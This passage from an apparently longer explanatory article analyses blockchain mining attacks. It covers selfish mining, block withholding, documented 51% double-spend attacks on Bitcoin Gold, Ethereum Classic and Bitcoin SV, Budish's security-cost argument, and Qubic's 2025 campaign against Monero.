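Selfish mining also makes double spending cheaper. The pool can put the conflicting payment in its hidden branch, and if that branch loses, the pool is no worse off than if it had mined selfishly without the double spend. Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that any miner who profits from selfish mining can therefore attempt double spends for free. Rosenfeld's estimates of how large a payment is safe assumed that a failed attack costs the attacker its block rewards, so they are too high when the attacker is a selfish pool above the threshold.

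### Attacks from inside a pool

A related attack, called block withholding, exploits pools that pay their members for near-miss solutions. A member can submit its near misses, collect its pay, and throw away any solution that would have earned the pool a block. Doger and Ulukus mention that the Eligius pool announced in 2014 that it had lost 300 bitcoins to such an attack.

In the more refined version of the attack, the attacker keeps the full solution in reserve. If someone outside the pool finds a block, the attacker releases its solution to create a tie, hoping that the pool will win and the attacker will collect its share. The attacker also moves more of its machines into or out of the pool while it holds a solution.

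In one of Doger and Ulukus's examples, an attacker with 20% of the hashrate targets a pool with 4%, and γ is 0.75. The attacker's share of the rewards rises to 20.4%. The gain is small but immediate, whereas selfish mining begins with a loss. Honest miners outside the pool also gain, often more than the attacker, at the expense of the pool's other members. Doger and Ulukus conclude that small pools are at immediate risk. But the attack only moves money between miners and gives the attacker no power over the ledger, so it is a weaker threat to the blockchain as a whole.

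### Would a selfish pool grow into a majority?

Eyal and Sirer expected a selfish mining pool to grow. Above the threshold, each member's income rises with the size of the pool. With γ at 0, members of a 35% pool earn about 5% more than their fair share, members of a 40% pool 21% more, and members of a 45% pool 45% more. Miners outside the pool earn less than their fair share. Rational miners would therefore want to join, and existing members would want to let them in because each newcomer raises every member's income.

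Nothing in the protocol would stop the pool from growing to a majority. It could then ignore all other blocks and take every reward, so its operator would control the currency, and it would have no reason to accept more members. Eyal and Sirer call this a phase transition and expected it to follow as soon as any pool above the threshold started mining selfishly.

A pool might even reach a majority without recruiting anyone. Doger and Ulukus point out that honest miners who lose income may switch off their machines or move to another coin, which raises the pool's share. Eyal and Sirer's formula suggests that these departures could lead to more. Suppose a pool with 40% of the hashrate mines selfishly with γ at 0 and the coin's price stays the same. Once the difficulty has adjusted, the honest miners earn 14% less per machine than before the attack. If a sixth of them leave, the pool's share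 rises to 44.4%, and after the next adjustment the remaining honest miners earn 26% less per machine than before the attack. Miners who stay normally earn more when others leave, but here they earn less, so more of them have reason to leave.

The best-known objection to this story is that selfish mining loses money at first. Until the difficulty adjusts, the pool has only thrown away some of its own blocks. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco showed in *On profitability of selfish mining* (2018) that the strategy beats honest mining only after an adjustment. *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020) puts the delay at about 10 weeks in one case, which *The mathematics of Bitcoin* (2020) identifies as a pool with 10% of the hashrate and γ at 0.9.

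Larger pools break even sooner. With γ at 0, a formula from Doger and Ulukus gives a break-even time of nearly 15 weeks for a 35% pool, just under five weeks for a 40% pool and less than four weeks for a 45% pool. For the 40% pool, the first difficulty adjustment takes about 20 days to arrive because the ledger is growing slowly, and the pool's income is 15% below normal until then. They find that the break-even time is under eight weeks for a wide range of pool sizes and values of γ.

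A pool with thin margins may not survive even that long. *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin* (2020) models a pool that mines selfishly for one difficulty period and honestly for the next. In its example, the first period is profitable only if electricity costs less than about three fifths of the price the pool could afford in the second. Some researchers have suggested alternating between selfish and honest periods to shorten the wait. According to Doger and Ulukus, this brings an early profit that disappears in the next selfish period, and continuous selfish mining is ahead within five weeks in a wide range of cases. The initial loss therefore deters small or indebted pools, but a large pool with some savings could afford it.

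During these weeks, before the strategy becomes profitable, leaving the pool makes financial sense only for members who can mine a different coin or expect the attack to fail. Honest miners on the same blockchain are losing even more. In the 40% example, a machine in the selfish pool earns about 85% of its normal income before the first adjustment, while a machine outside it earns about 61%, so a member who moved to an honest pool would be worse off.

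Selfish mining is harder to hide than Eyal and Sirer suggest. They argue that the pool can publish its blocks from many network addresses, collect its rewards under many names, and adjust its behaviour to pass a test for selfish mining. If honest miners joined the pool to leak its secret blocks, the operator could show different blocks to different members and expel whoever leaked. These measures would protect the pool's identity but wouldn't hide the attack. Eyal and Sirer report that accidental forks occurred about once every 60 blocks, whereas in the 40% example nearly 300 out of every 1,000 blocks become orphans. The honest miners have already published most of these orphans, so anyone running a node could notice within a day or two that something was wrong.

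Once people know what the pool is doing, the price of the coin may fall. That would hurt the pool, which holds its rewards in that coin and has probably spent heavily on machines that can only mine. Eyal and Sirer reply that the coin need not become worthless, because an operator who controls it would want to preserve its value and would keep processing payments. They concede that control by a single operator might put off many users.

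*Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) finds the same problem in a related attack, in which a coalition excludes other participants to share their rewards. Excluding more of them raises each remaining member's earnings, but also makes the victims more likely to become suspicious, move to another blockchain and bring the price down. None of the thresholds accounts for how far the price would fall, which is the most important unknown in the argument. A 40% pool with γ at 0 gains 21% more coins, so a lasting price fall of about 17% would cancel its gain.

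Some miners would also refuse to take part on principle. Eyal and Sirer accept this but guess that such miners are few, certainly less than the two thirds of the total needed to keep a selfish pool below one third.

The record since 2013 does not support the prediction of a rapid collapse. When Eyal and Sirer wrote, some pools already had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's hashrate and at times one had more than a third, so they called for immediate action. Yet twelve years later, Doger and Ulukus wrote that selfish mining had rarely, if ever, been observed. Even the Qubic pool's 2025 campaign against the cryptocurrency Monero earned less than its hashrate share, according to *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025). Eyal and Sirer were right that miners below one half can have an incentive to cheat, but in Bitcoin that incentive has apparently not been strong enough to start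 a rush into selfish mining. Its strength depends on the expected price, the cost of waiting and the miners' other options.

### Defences

Eyal and Sirer propose changing how miners handle ties. A miner that learns of two branches of equal length should pass both on and choose at random which to build on. About half of the honest mining power will then build on the pool's block, however well connected the pool is. This sets γ to 1/2 and raises the threshold from near zero to one quarter. Miners could adopt the change one at a time, and each one who did would make the attack a little less profitable.

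But the change also raises γ for pools whose γ would otherwise be below 1/2. A badly connected pool that needs about 33% of the hashrate under the present rule would need only 23.21% under the new one. Whether the change helps therefore depends on how well connected selfish pools are. If Eyal and Sirer are right that an operator can cheaply push γ towards 1, the change is a large improvement, but if γ is usually close to 0, it makes selfish mining easier. Doger and Ulukus note that Bitcoin's miners still build on the block they received first.

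The pool profits only because the puzzle becomes easier, so another approach is to count orphan blocks in the difficulty adjustment. The puzzle would then stay as hard as before, and a 40% pool with γ at 0 would keep collecting 341 rewards instead of the 400 it could have earned by mining honestly. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved that honest mining earns the most over time under such a rule.

Doger and Ulukus doubt that this settles the matter. The pool loses 15% of its income under the new rule, but the honest miners lose 39% of theirs, and those who can no longer cover their costs will leave. A pool that could bear the loss for longer than its competitors might still end up in control. Their objection is reasonable if the pool wants to dominate the blockchain, but a pool that only wants more income next month would have no reason to start the attack.

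Other proposals replace larger parts of the protocol. StrongChain gives miners credit for near-miss solutions as well as full ones. According to *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains*, it raises the profit threshold by 10% compared with Bitcoin's. Colordag aims to make honest mining the best choice, with rare exceptions, for any coalition below one half. That would put the threshold at one half, where most people had assumed it already was. The 2022 post about Colordag describes selfish mining as a vulnerability of every working blockchain its authors knew of.

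## Majority attacks on smaller blockchains

Selfish mining has remained mostly theoretical, but attackers have used majorities to rewrite smaller blockchains many times. Baruwa, Bhattacherjee and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions of Cryptocurrency Attacks*, searched news sites, forums and Twitter and found 31 majority attacks between June 2013 and August 2021. They class two of these as threats or averted attacks, including the only one involving Bitcoin. Thirteen of the 31 occurred in 2018. Six coins account for 15 of the 31, led by Ethereum Classic with four and Bitcoin Gold with three. The search may have missed attacks on obscure coins. It also stopped in August 2021 because the researchers lacked the resources to continue, so the list can't show whether attacks have since become rarer.

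A list compiled this way includes only reported attacks. The usual victims are cryptocurrency exchanges, which have a reason to keep quiet because customers might take a large loss as a sign of insolvency. Attacks also leave few traces for anyone who was not watching at the time. The MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *51% Attacks* describes a system that continuously monitors scores of proof-of-work coins to catch attacks that go unreported. Since June 2019 it has detected more than 40 reorganizations at least six blocks deep. Some were hundreds of blocks deep and contained double spends. A deep reorganization is not proof of an attack, because a powerful miner with a bad connection can cause one by accident, but Bitcoin's accidental reorganizations almost never go beyond one block.

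### The best-documented cases

The table lists the main attacks on three coins, valued in dollars at the prices of the time.

| Coin and date | Depth in blocks | Amount double-spent | Source of hashrate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, 16–19 May 2018 | up to 22 | up to 388,000 coins ($18m) | unknown | longer waits, new mining algorithm |
| Ethereum Classic, 5–8 January 2019 | over 100 | 219,500 coins ($1.1m) | unknown | Coinbase paused the coin |
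| Bitcoin Gold, 23–24 January 2020 | 14 and 15 | 7,167 coins ($70,000–87,500) | probably rented | longer waits |
| Bitcoin Gold, 1–10 July 2020 | over 1,300, rejected | none | rented | checkpoint |
| Ethereum Classic, 31 July–1 August 2020 | about 3,600 | 807,260 coins ($5.6m) | rented | plan for new defences |
| Ethereum Classic, 5–6 August 2020 | 4,236 | about 238,000 coins ($1.7m) | probably rented | as above |
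| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | over 7,000 | unclear | unknown | exchanges threatened delisting |
| Bitcoin SV, 24 June–9 July 2021 | about 4 | about $5m, claimed by one exchange | unknown | monitoring |
| Bitcoin SV, 3–4 August 2021 | 14 or about 100 | none, according to the coin's promoters | unknown | miners rejected the attacker's blocks |

The Ethereum Classic attack of 31 July 2020 is the easiest to follow. Ethereum Classic is the branch that kept the original rules when the Ethereum community split in 2016. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, happened to be running node software with a bug that made it refuse very deep reorganizations, so it still had the discarded branch after the rest of the network had switched. By comparing the two versions, Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reconstructs what happened:

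1. Between 29 and 31 July, the attacker withdrew about 807,000 coins from an exchange, which Bitquery identifies as OKEx, into five wallets.
2. At 16:36 UTC on 31 July, the attacker began to mine a secret branch with machines rented through NiceHash, a marketplace for computing power, at about double the usual price.
3. Within about an hour, the attacker put payments into the secret branch that moved the coins to other wallets of its own.
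4. Over the next nine hours, the attacker sent the same coins back to the exchange on the public branch, in many small payments. Once the exchange had credited them, the attacker could sell them for dollars or bitcoin and withdraw the proceeds.
5. At 04:53 the next morning, the attacker published the secret branch. The network switched to it, and the deposits disappeared from the ledger.

The attacker therefore kept the coins and whatever the exchange had paid out for them. The rental cost about $192,000. The attacker double-spent $5.6 million and also collected 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth about $90,000 at the same price. The secret branch contained only 11 transactions, and Bitquery suggests this is why some people first thought a miner had lost its internet connection.

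Six days later, the same attacker attacked again with coins left over from the first attack. According to Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August*, which covers the night of 5–6 August despite its title, the attacker spent about 15 hours mining 4,236 blocks and tried to double-spend 465,444 coins. Bitquery could trace about half of them to victims. Bitfinex, another exchange, lost about 143,000, and a service that Bitquery could not identify lost 95,000. The third attack, on 29 August, replaced the most blocks, but The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) reported that the losses were unclear.

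The 2019 attack on Ethereum Classic was smaller, and early accounts of it conflicted. Coinbase, a large American exchange, detected it on 5 January and paused transfers of the coin. IT Pro's *Coinbase halts trading of Ethereum Classic after attack* reports a reorganization of more than 100 blocks and double spends that Coinbase first put at 88,500 coins and later at 219,500. The coin's developers initially denied that the network was under attack, according to ESJ's *Coinbase, Bitfly Say Reorganizations Detected on Ethereum Classic's Blockchain* (2019).

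Bitcoin Gold split from Bitcoin in 2017 so that people could mine it with ordinary graphics cards. Its 2018 attack is the most expensive in the table, but the $18 million figure is an upper limit. Fortune (2018) repeated it from another site, which had added up 76 transactions, assuming all of them were part of the fraud. Bitcoin Gold, the organisation behind the coin, said it could count the attacks but could not tell how many had succeeded against an exchange. The attacker had chosen easy targets. CoinGeek reported reversals up to 22 blocks deep, while a developers' advisory quoted by Security Affairs said some exchanges had been waiting for fewer than five confirmations.

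Two more reorganizations hit Bitcoin Gold in January 2020. LexBlog (2020) reports that 7,167 coins, worth about $87,500, were double-spent, and mentions the suspicion that the attacker rented machines through NiceHash. The exchange Binance let customers trade deposits after six confirmations and withdraw the proceeds after twelve. The reorganizations were 14 and 15 blocks deep, just enough to get past both limits. At NiceHash prices, each would have cost about $1,700, and the block rewards would have returned roughly that amount. The attacker's net cost would therefore have been almost nothing even if the exchange had caught the fraud in time.

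The evidence for Bitcoin SV is the most disputed. The coin split from Bitcoin Cash, itself an offshoot of Bitcoin, and had a market value of about $2.6 billion at the time of the August 2021 attack, according to BNN Bloomberg. CoinDesk's *BSV Suffers 51% Attack* (2021) gives two estimates of the first reorganization on 3 August. Coin Metrics, an analytics firm, saw 14 blocks replaced, while the security expert Kim Nilsson and the lead developer of the data site Blockchair put the figure at about 100, with 570,000 transactions erased. BSV Blockchain, which promotes the coin, says the attacker lost money in August. Its article *On the white paper view of hidden chains and double-spends* estimates that the attacker spent $200,000 and double-spent nothing. But a later article on the same site, about who might have gained from the attack, puts the cost of a secret 100-block branch at around $20,000.

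The losses probably occurred in the earlier wave, when reorganizations of about four blocks looked like the work of a badly connected miner. The attacker encouraged this impression by using the name and payout address of Zulupool, a genuine mining pool. Nobody reported a loss at first, but court filings later showed that the exchange BitMart claimed to have lost about $5 million through some 90 user accounts. The MIT group warned about this behaviour, and the four small reorganizations may have cost more than the dramatic ones in August.

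### Why a small chain's hashrate protects it so little

The attacker of 31 July 2020 mined very few Ethereum Classic blocks before that day and stopped right after the attack. Anyone studying the coin's mining on 30 July would have found no miner close to a majority of the hashrate. A day later, the attacker had more than half, because it had brought in machines from elsewhere.

Ethereum Classic used nearly the same mining algorithm as Ethereum, so the same machines could mine either coin. At the end of August 2020, The Block reported a hashrate of 2 trillion hashes per second for Ethereum Classic and 202 trillion for Ethereum. A little over 1% of Ethereum's machines could therefore have outpaced all of Ethereum Classic's miners. The Block also cites estimates from the site Crypto51, based on rental prices, that an attack would cost $4,860 an hour on Ethereum Classic and $474,600 an hour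 on Ethereum.

These estimates are somewhat too low because they leave out the attacker's effect on the rental price. At $4,860 an hour, the 12 hours of the first attack would have cost about $58,000. The attacker paid more than three times as much, though the hashrate may also have been higher a month earlier. The actual cost was still only about 3% of the amount double-spent.

Bitcoin Gold was in a similar position in 2018. Several other coins also used its mining algorithm, Equihash, and its developers wrote that the largest of them, Zcash, had about ten times the hashrate of the smaller ones. They thought the attacker chose Bitcoin Gold over other small Equihash coins because more large exchanges traded it and it had enough buyers to absorb a large sale.

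Bitcoin SV uses SHA-256, the same algorithm as Bitcoin. Nilsson told CoinDesk that this made attacks on it and similar coins "cheap and straightforward to perform".

According to Lovejoy's *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold*, people now commonly regard a coin as insecure if it has a low hashrate, is not the largest coin using its algorithm, or uses an algorithm with an active rental market. Bitcoin was different, at least in March 2020, because its miners had paid for their equipment in advance and were reluctant to rent out much of it. Renting removes what would otherwise be an attacker's largest expense, because a renter pays only for the hours it uses and has no stake in what the machines are worth afterwards.

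Whether an attacker can catch up in the race between branches therefore depends on its share of the hashrate during the attack. For a large coin mined with specialised machines, today's share is a fair guide to next week's. For a small coin, the relevant total also includes the hashrate of every machine that could switch to it. On Ethereum Classic, that total was about a hundred times the visible hashrate.

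### What the defenders did

Exchanges usually responded by waiting for more confirmations. After the 2018 attack, Bitcoin Gold's developers asked exchanges to wait for 50 blocks. Binance raised its requirement for withdrawals to 20 in 2020, and many exchanges required more than 150 for Bitcoin SV in 2021. A longer wait only makes the attack more expensive for someone with a majority of the hashrate. At January 2020 prices, each Bitcoin Gold block cost an attacker about $115 to produce, so a branch of 50 blocks would cost less than $6,000, and block rewards would cover most of that.

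Bitcoin Gold also changed its algorithm in July 2018. Its developers expected this to make the blockchain much safer, because no large pool of machines would already be using the new algorithm to mine other coins. By January 2020, though, NiceHash had a rental market for that algorithm too. The change may have made the coin relatively safe for a year and a half, but the coin had been created for mining on graphics cards, which can switch between algorithms.

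The Bitcoin Gold developers responded more successfully to an attack in July 2020. According to The Block's *Bitcoin Gold devs say they stopped an 'extremely long' block reorganization attack* (2020), they noticed early that an attacker was renting machines and mining in secret. They then privately gave pools and exchanges updated software with a checkpoint, a rule that the chain must include a particular block even if another branch contains more work. When the attacker published more than 1,300 blocks after almost ten days, the updated nodes rejected them automatically.

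The Block reports that the attacker was trying to collect over 8,000 coins, worth more than $75,000. At 6.25 coins each, 1,300 blocks would have paid about that many coins in rewards, so the attacker may have planned to collect the mining income, with or without a double spend.

The defenders of Bitcoin SV tried something similar after it was attacked. Miners refused to build on the attacker's blocks, and the coin's association recommended that other node operators mark them as invalid. The association argues that nodes online at the time know which of two conflicting payments came first, and should reject a longer branch that contradicts that order. In its view, only nodes that were offline have to rely on the amount of work to choose between branches.

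The argument is reasonable up to a point, since anyone who watched the public branch grow would find a secret 100-block branch suspicious. But not everyone follows the advice at the same time. Nilsson told CoinDesk that the advice had split the network further because nodes now disagreed about the latest block, and Coin Metrics found pools mining at completely different heights. These reports are hard to reconcile with the association's claim that the network "continued unimpeded."

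Both defences suspend the most-work rule that gives a majority its power. They worked because a small number of developers, pools and exchanges knew each other and could agree quickly. Proof of work was meant to make that kind of coordination unnecessary. If the same group were mistaken or corrupt, it could discard honest blocks in the same way.

*Double-Spend Counterattacks*, by Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, describes a defence that doesn't change the rule. After a reorganization, the victim can rent machines too and extend the original branch until it overtakes the attacker's. Suppose an exchange has just lost $53,000 to a 15-block reorganization that cost $1,700. The exchange would gain by spending a few thousand dollars to reverse it, and the attacker would then have a similar reason to extend their own branch again. An attacker who knew that the exchange would always be willing to continue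 for longer would not start.

Their result assumes that the victim suffers some damage to its reputation if it loses, while an anonymous attacker does not, and that the attack becomes more expensive as it continues, for instance because the coin's price falls. Lovejoy, who worked with the same group at MIT, writes that the monitoring system later detected what looked like real counterattacks on Bitcoin Gold. His master's thesis, *An empirical analysis of chain reorganizations and double-spend attacks on proof-of-work cryptocurrencies* (2020), concludes only that counterattacking "may be" a viable strategy. Counterattacking would not stop an attacker who did not care about losing money.

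Exchanges can also stop trading a coin altogether. Bittrex removed Bitcoin Gold in 2018 after its developers refused to help pay for the losses, and major exchanges told The Block in 2020 that Ethereum Classic could be removed too. This protects the exchange but seriously harms everyone who holds the coin.

### Budish's argument: security as a running cost

The economist Eric Budish argued in 2018 that this kind of weakness can also affect larger coins. Mining is open to anyone, so miners keep adding machines until the cost of running them uses up the rewards. If a blockchain pays miners a reward of P for each block, honest miners together will spend about P on each block.

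An outsider with slightly more machines than all the honest miners therefore also spends about P for every ten minutes of attack. If the attack lasts as long as it normally takes to find k blocks, it costs about k × P. To deter a theft worth V, the network needs k × P > V, or

P > V/k

*Pravuil* (2021) states this condition with a different letter for k and adds that P is a recurring payment while V is a one-off gain.

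Suppose a blockchain with ten-minute blocks pays miners $300,000 a block, or about $16 billion a year, and an attack takes 20 blocks. The attack costs $6 million, so nobody motivated by money would attack to steal less than that. To make a $60 million theft unprofitable, the blockchain would have to pay $3 million a block, or about $158 billion a year, whether or not anyone attacked. Alternatively, merchants could wait ten times as long before treating a payment as final, so that an attack would have to last about 33 hours. Either the payments or the wait must increase in proportion to the largest theft that the blockchain has to withstand.

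According to *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* (2019), Budish concluded that Bitcoin "would be majority attacked if it became sufficiently economically important".

In the Ethereum Classic attack, the attacker paid $192,000 to double-spend $5.6 million. Ignoring block rewards, the theft would have been unprofitable only if the hashrate had cost about 30 times as much or the exchange had waited 30 times as long, about two weeks.

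The cost may be lower still, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks in its branch. *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* argues that the net cost can even be negative, in which case raising the reward cannot satisfy the condition. The January 2020 attacks on Bitcoin Gold, in which the rewards roughly covered the rental cost, fit this account better than Budish's simple version. The paper adds that a majority could attack in short bursts that honest nodes might not notice, and that the profits might encourage mining to concentrate.

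### The main reply: machines that become worthless

Budish's calculation counts only the attacker's cost of running the machines. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) writes this cost as c = rC + η, where C is the price of a machine, r is the interest rate for the period and η is the cost of electricity. This cost excludes the price itself because the attacker still owns the machine afterward and can keep mining with it or sell it.

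Bitcoin's mining machines can only compute SHA-256, so if a successful attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's machines would lose much of their value.

Suppose the machines on the $300,000-a-block network are worth $10 billion in total, and an attacker buys the same number. Running the attacker's machines for a day costs about $43 million. If the attack halves their value, the attacker also loses $5 billion, more than a hundred times as much. Starting from Budish's argument, *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* reaches a similar view, that the consequences after an attack have the greatest potential to deter it.

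This reply is convincing for an attacker that owns specialised machines and has no other use for them, but it fails for every coin in the table. A renter does not own the machines, and an owner could switch them to another coin. Graphics cards used to attack Ethereum Classic could go back to mining Ethereum the next morning, and SHA-256 machines used to attack Bitcoin SV could go back to mining Bitcoin.

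The reply also depends on the price collapsing after an attack. Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic both survived their first attacks well enough that attackers came back. If a large coin proved equally resilient, its attackers would keep most of the value of their machines, so the risk of losing that value would deter them less.

### GHash.io, a majority that did not attack

The best-known majority on Bitcoin itself belonged to GHash.io, a mining pool that started in 2013 as part of the exchange CEX.io and briefly passed half of the network's hashrate in June 2014. Baruwa and colleagues date the event to 12 and 13 June and list it as a threat because no attack followed.

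The news alone lowered the price of a bitcoin from $633 to about $600 and led Peter Todd, a well-known Bitcoin developer, to sell half of his coins. In July the pool promised to stay below 40% of the hashrate. It asked other pools to do the same and proposed a committee of pools, Bitcoin businesses and specialists to watch for the problem. The pool had stopped mining by the end of 2015, as the price of bitcoin fell.

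GHash.io had commercial reasons not to attack Bitcoin. Its owner ran an exchange and sold shares in mining hardware, and both businesses depended on demand for bitcoin. The pool's majority was also fragile, because it depended on members who owned their machines and could move them to another pool. This seems to support the view that large miners have too much to lose to attack.

Nakamoto expected a greedy majority to find honest mining more profitable. GHash.io did mine honestly, but this is weaker support for Nakamoto's view than it seems. Pool members owned some of the machines whose value an attack would have destroyed, so the operator would not have borne the whole loss. Members who disapproved could have left, but only after they noticed, and pool members often cannot inspect the payments in the blocks they work on. An attack lasting a few hours might have ended before many of them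 had moved. One pool's restraint over two days is also little evidence of what a more desperate operator would do.

The 40% promise was also an odd remedy, because 40% is too little for a majority attack but well above the roughly one third at which selfish mining is profitable even for a badly connected pool.

### Attackers who want the coin to fail

The deterrents described so far all depend on the attacker wanting the coin to keep its value. In 2013 Joshua Kroll, Ian Davey and Edward Felten described an attacker who wants to destroy that value. They called this a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold becomes more valuable. The attacker's payoff comes from outside the coin's economy. The attacker might have bet on the price falling, hold a competing currency, or be a government that wants the coin gone.

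Such an attacker aims to cause the collapse in price that deters other miners. The Goldfinger scenario and the arguments of Budish's critics therefore have opposite implications. An attack that would destroy the coin is too expensive for a thief who owns specialised machines, but attractive to a saboteur. If the coin would survive, the saboteur gains nothing, but the thief can keep using the machines.

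*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) describes how an attacker could combine theft with a bet against the coin, bribing existing miners to join in instead of buying machines. The paper argues that this is cheapest when mining is spread among many small miners, because each bears little of the damage and barely affects whether the attack succeeds. It estimates the expected cost of reversing 150 blocks, about a day of Bitcoin's history, at less than 12,200 bitcoins, or about $310 million at the time. The worst-case cost was about 2.35 million bitcoins, or $60 billion, but the paper considers this so unlikely that an attacker might be able to insure against it.

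The attacker recovers this money with a short sale, in which a trader sells borrowed coins and has to return the same number later. Suppose it borrows 20,000 bitcoins and sells them, then buys another 20,000 and sells those at about the same price. It uses the attack to reverse the second sale, returns the recovered coins to the lender, and keeps the money from the first sale. Since the expected cost was 12,200 bitcoins, a successful attack on this scale would leave a profit of about 7,800. If the attack fails, the attacker is in the same position as an ordinary short seller and still gains if the scare lowers the price.

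The profit comes mainly from the double spend, so this is not a pure Goldfinger attack. It also needs lenders and buyers for a very large number of coins, and they might become suspicious. Nobody has tried to bribe thousands of miners at once, so an attacker can't count on buying the attack for the estimated $310 million. The estimate is also about 13 times the 150 block rewards that Budish's formula gives for an attack of the same length, though Budish's attacker would first have to find as many machines as all the honest miners have.

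A government would not need a trading profit. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) cites an estimate by Harvey that a week-long majority attack on Bitcoin would cost about $6 billion at 2025 hardware and energy prices. Most thieves could not raise this sum or steal enough to recover it, but a large state could afford it if it saw a strategic benefit. The state would still need to obtain machines and electricity without alerting miners, pools and exchanges, who have shown on much smaller coins that they will set aside the rule of following the chain with the most work in an emergency.

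The recorded attacks look like theft, since the attackers deposited coins at exchanges and then reversed the deposits. Bitcoin SV is the only case where someone has suggested sabotage. The later BSV Blockchain article raises the possibility that the real gain came from stopping the coin's rise. According to the article, the price was about $450 shortly before the attacks and never recovered, and daily trading volume fell from over $1 billion to less than $100 million. But it offers no evidence that anyone had bet on the price falling, and exchanges demanding 150 confirmations would have discouraged trading whatever the attacker intended.

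## Monero in 2025: a claimed majority and a measured minority

Most attackers of smaller coins hid their identities, but Qubic, a blockchain project with its own token, announced its plan publicly. In July 2025 it said it would take more than half of the hashrate of Monero, a cryptocurrency that conceals who pays whom, and in August it claimed to have succeeded. Its real share was much smaller, though large enough to disrupt the network for weeks.

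### How Qubic attracted miners

People mine Monero on the processors of ordinary computers, because its algorithm, RandomX, gives specialised chips little advantage. Anyone with a suitable computer can start or stop mining, or change pools, at almost no cost. Miners' combined rewards are also modest, at about 430 coins a day, worth around $120,000 at the time, according to Ved's *Monero’s Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security*, an analysis for Coin Metrics.

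Sergey Ivancheglo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency IOTA, leads Qubic, whose miners divide their processing between AI training and Monero mining. According to ForkLog's *Qubic versus Monero* (2025), Qubic first sold all the Monero its miners earned, then bought its own tokens with the money and destroyed them to try to raise their price. After a vote, it destroyed only half of the tokens and paid the other half to miners as a bonus. ForkLog reports that mining through Qubic was at one point nearly three times as profitable as mining Monero directly. Because these returns depended on the price of Qubic's token, a fall in that price would have made the pool less attractive.

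Qubic's reported share of Monero's hashrate rose from under 2% on 18 May to over 27% in July, according to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025). It was briefly the largest Monero pool, then dropped to seventh after a backlash. DL News' *Monero miners lampoon Qubic’s thwarted 51% attack as publicity stunt* puts the July peak at up to 40% and says miners boycotted the pool. Ivancheglo said Qubic would aim for 51% between 2 and 31 August and would stop publishing its hashrate on 2 August, removing the easiest way to check its later claims.

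Instead of buying or renting machines, Qubic gathered hashrate by offering other miners a better deal. Dan Dadybayo, a researcher quoted by The Block, estimated that $7,000 to $10,000 a day would buy a majority. That figure makes sense only as a bonus on top of normal mining income, and it was probably too low. According to ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report*, Qubic's miners and node operators received tokens worth about $200,000 over a period in which the pool mined some 750 Monero coins. A pool with 35% of the hashrate would need about five days to mine that many, which would put the payments at about $40,000 a day. Some of that money paid for Qubic's other work, but the pool still fell short of a majority.

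### Where the 51% came from

On 12 August, Qubic replaced six blocks of Monero's public chain, from height 3,475,995 to 3,476,000, according to the news site Coinspeaker. In a sponsored announcement in The Defiant, *Qubic Overtakes Monero’s Hash Rate in Live “51% Takeover Demo”*, Qubic claimed "over 51% hashrate". It also said that it had used selfish mining, which it described as workable with as little as 33–40% of the hashrate.

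The evidence for the larger number was thin. Rekt's *Hashrate Heist or Hype?* reports that a Qubic developer pointed to a window of 122 blocks, about four hours at one block every two minutes, in which the pool had mined 63, or 51.6%. If the count includes only blocks in the accepted chain, it also overstates the pool's share of the hashrate, because selfish mining removes other miners' blocks from that chain. By Eyal and Sirer's formula, a selfish pool with about 41% of the hashrate would mine 51.6% of the accepted blocks even if all other miners built on the competing block whenever there was a tie.

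Members of the Qubic community then paid one of the project's harshest critics to check. In *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe examined the 24 hours up to noon on 12 August, using a wallet whose secret key Ivancheglo had given him. Of the 699 blocks, 250 (35.8%) had paid their reward to the wallet. The share varied during the day no more than would be expected by chance for a miner with about 35% of the hashrate.

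Deshe concluded that Qubic had at least 28% of the hashrate and that a majority was implausible. The 28% minimum assumes that Qubic won nearly every tie. If it won hardly any, as later measurements suggest, the same formula puts its hashrate at between 34% and 35% that day. Deshe also argued that a selfish pool with more than half of the hashrate would orphan everyone else's blocks indefinitely, but other miners still placed 449 blocks in the chain.

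Part of Qubic's hashrate was new to Monero. If Qubic had only switched existing miners to selfish mining, fewer blocks would have reached the chain and the difficulty would have dropped. Deshe found no drop and estimated that Qubic had brought in around 5% extra hashrate. He also found that the difficulty became much more erratic from 16 July, and guessed that Qubic was already testing its method more than two weeks before the announced start.

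### The deeper reorganization in September

On 14 September the network switched to a Qubic branch that replaced 18 blocks, the deepest reorganization in Monero's history. cryptonewz's *Monero Suffers Deepest-Ever Blockchain Reorganization, Invalidating 118 Transactions* (2025), a copy of a CoinDesk report, states as fact that Qubic had acquired more than half of Monero's mining power. The depth of the reorganization does not prove this. By Rosenfeld's formula, a miner with 35% of the hashrate who began a secret branch and never gave up would overtake a public branch of 18 blocks roughly 7% of the time. A selfish pool gives up sooner, so each attempt is less likely to succeed, but Qubic could try many times a day for weeks.

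The number of orphan blocks also fits a minority of the hashrate. A commentator quoted in the report counted 213 orphans alongside 720 other blocks in about a day and called this 29.5% of all blocks. But Monero normally accepts 720 blocks a day, so if the orphans came on top of those, they made up about 23% of all blocks found. Eyal and Sirer's model gives 23.5% for a pool with exactly one third of the hashrate.

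Ordinary users lost confirmed payments, which could happen without anyone attempting a double spend. Monero transactions refer to earlier coins by their position in the ledger, and a reorganization can change those positions. Recipients must wait ten blocks before spending new coins, which protects against shorter reorganizations. This one replaced eighteen blocks, so some payments became invalid and their senders had to make them again.

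### Counting blocks on a chain that hides its miners

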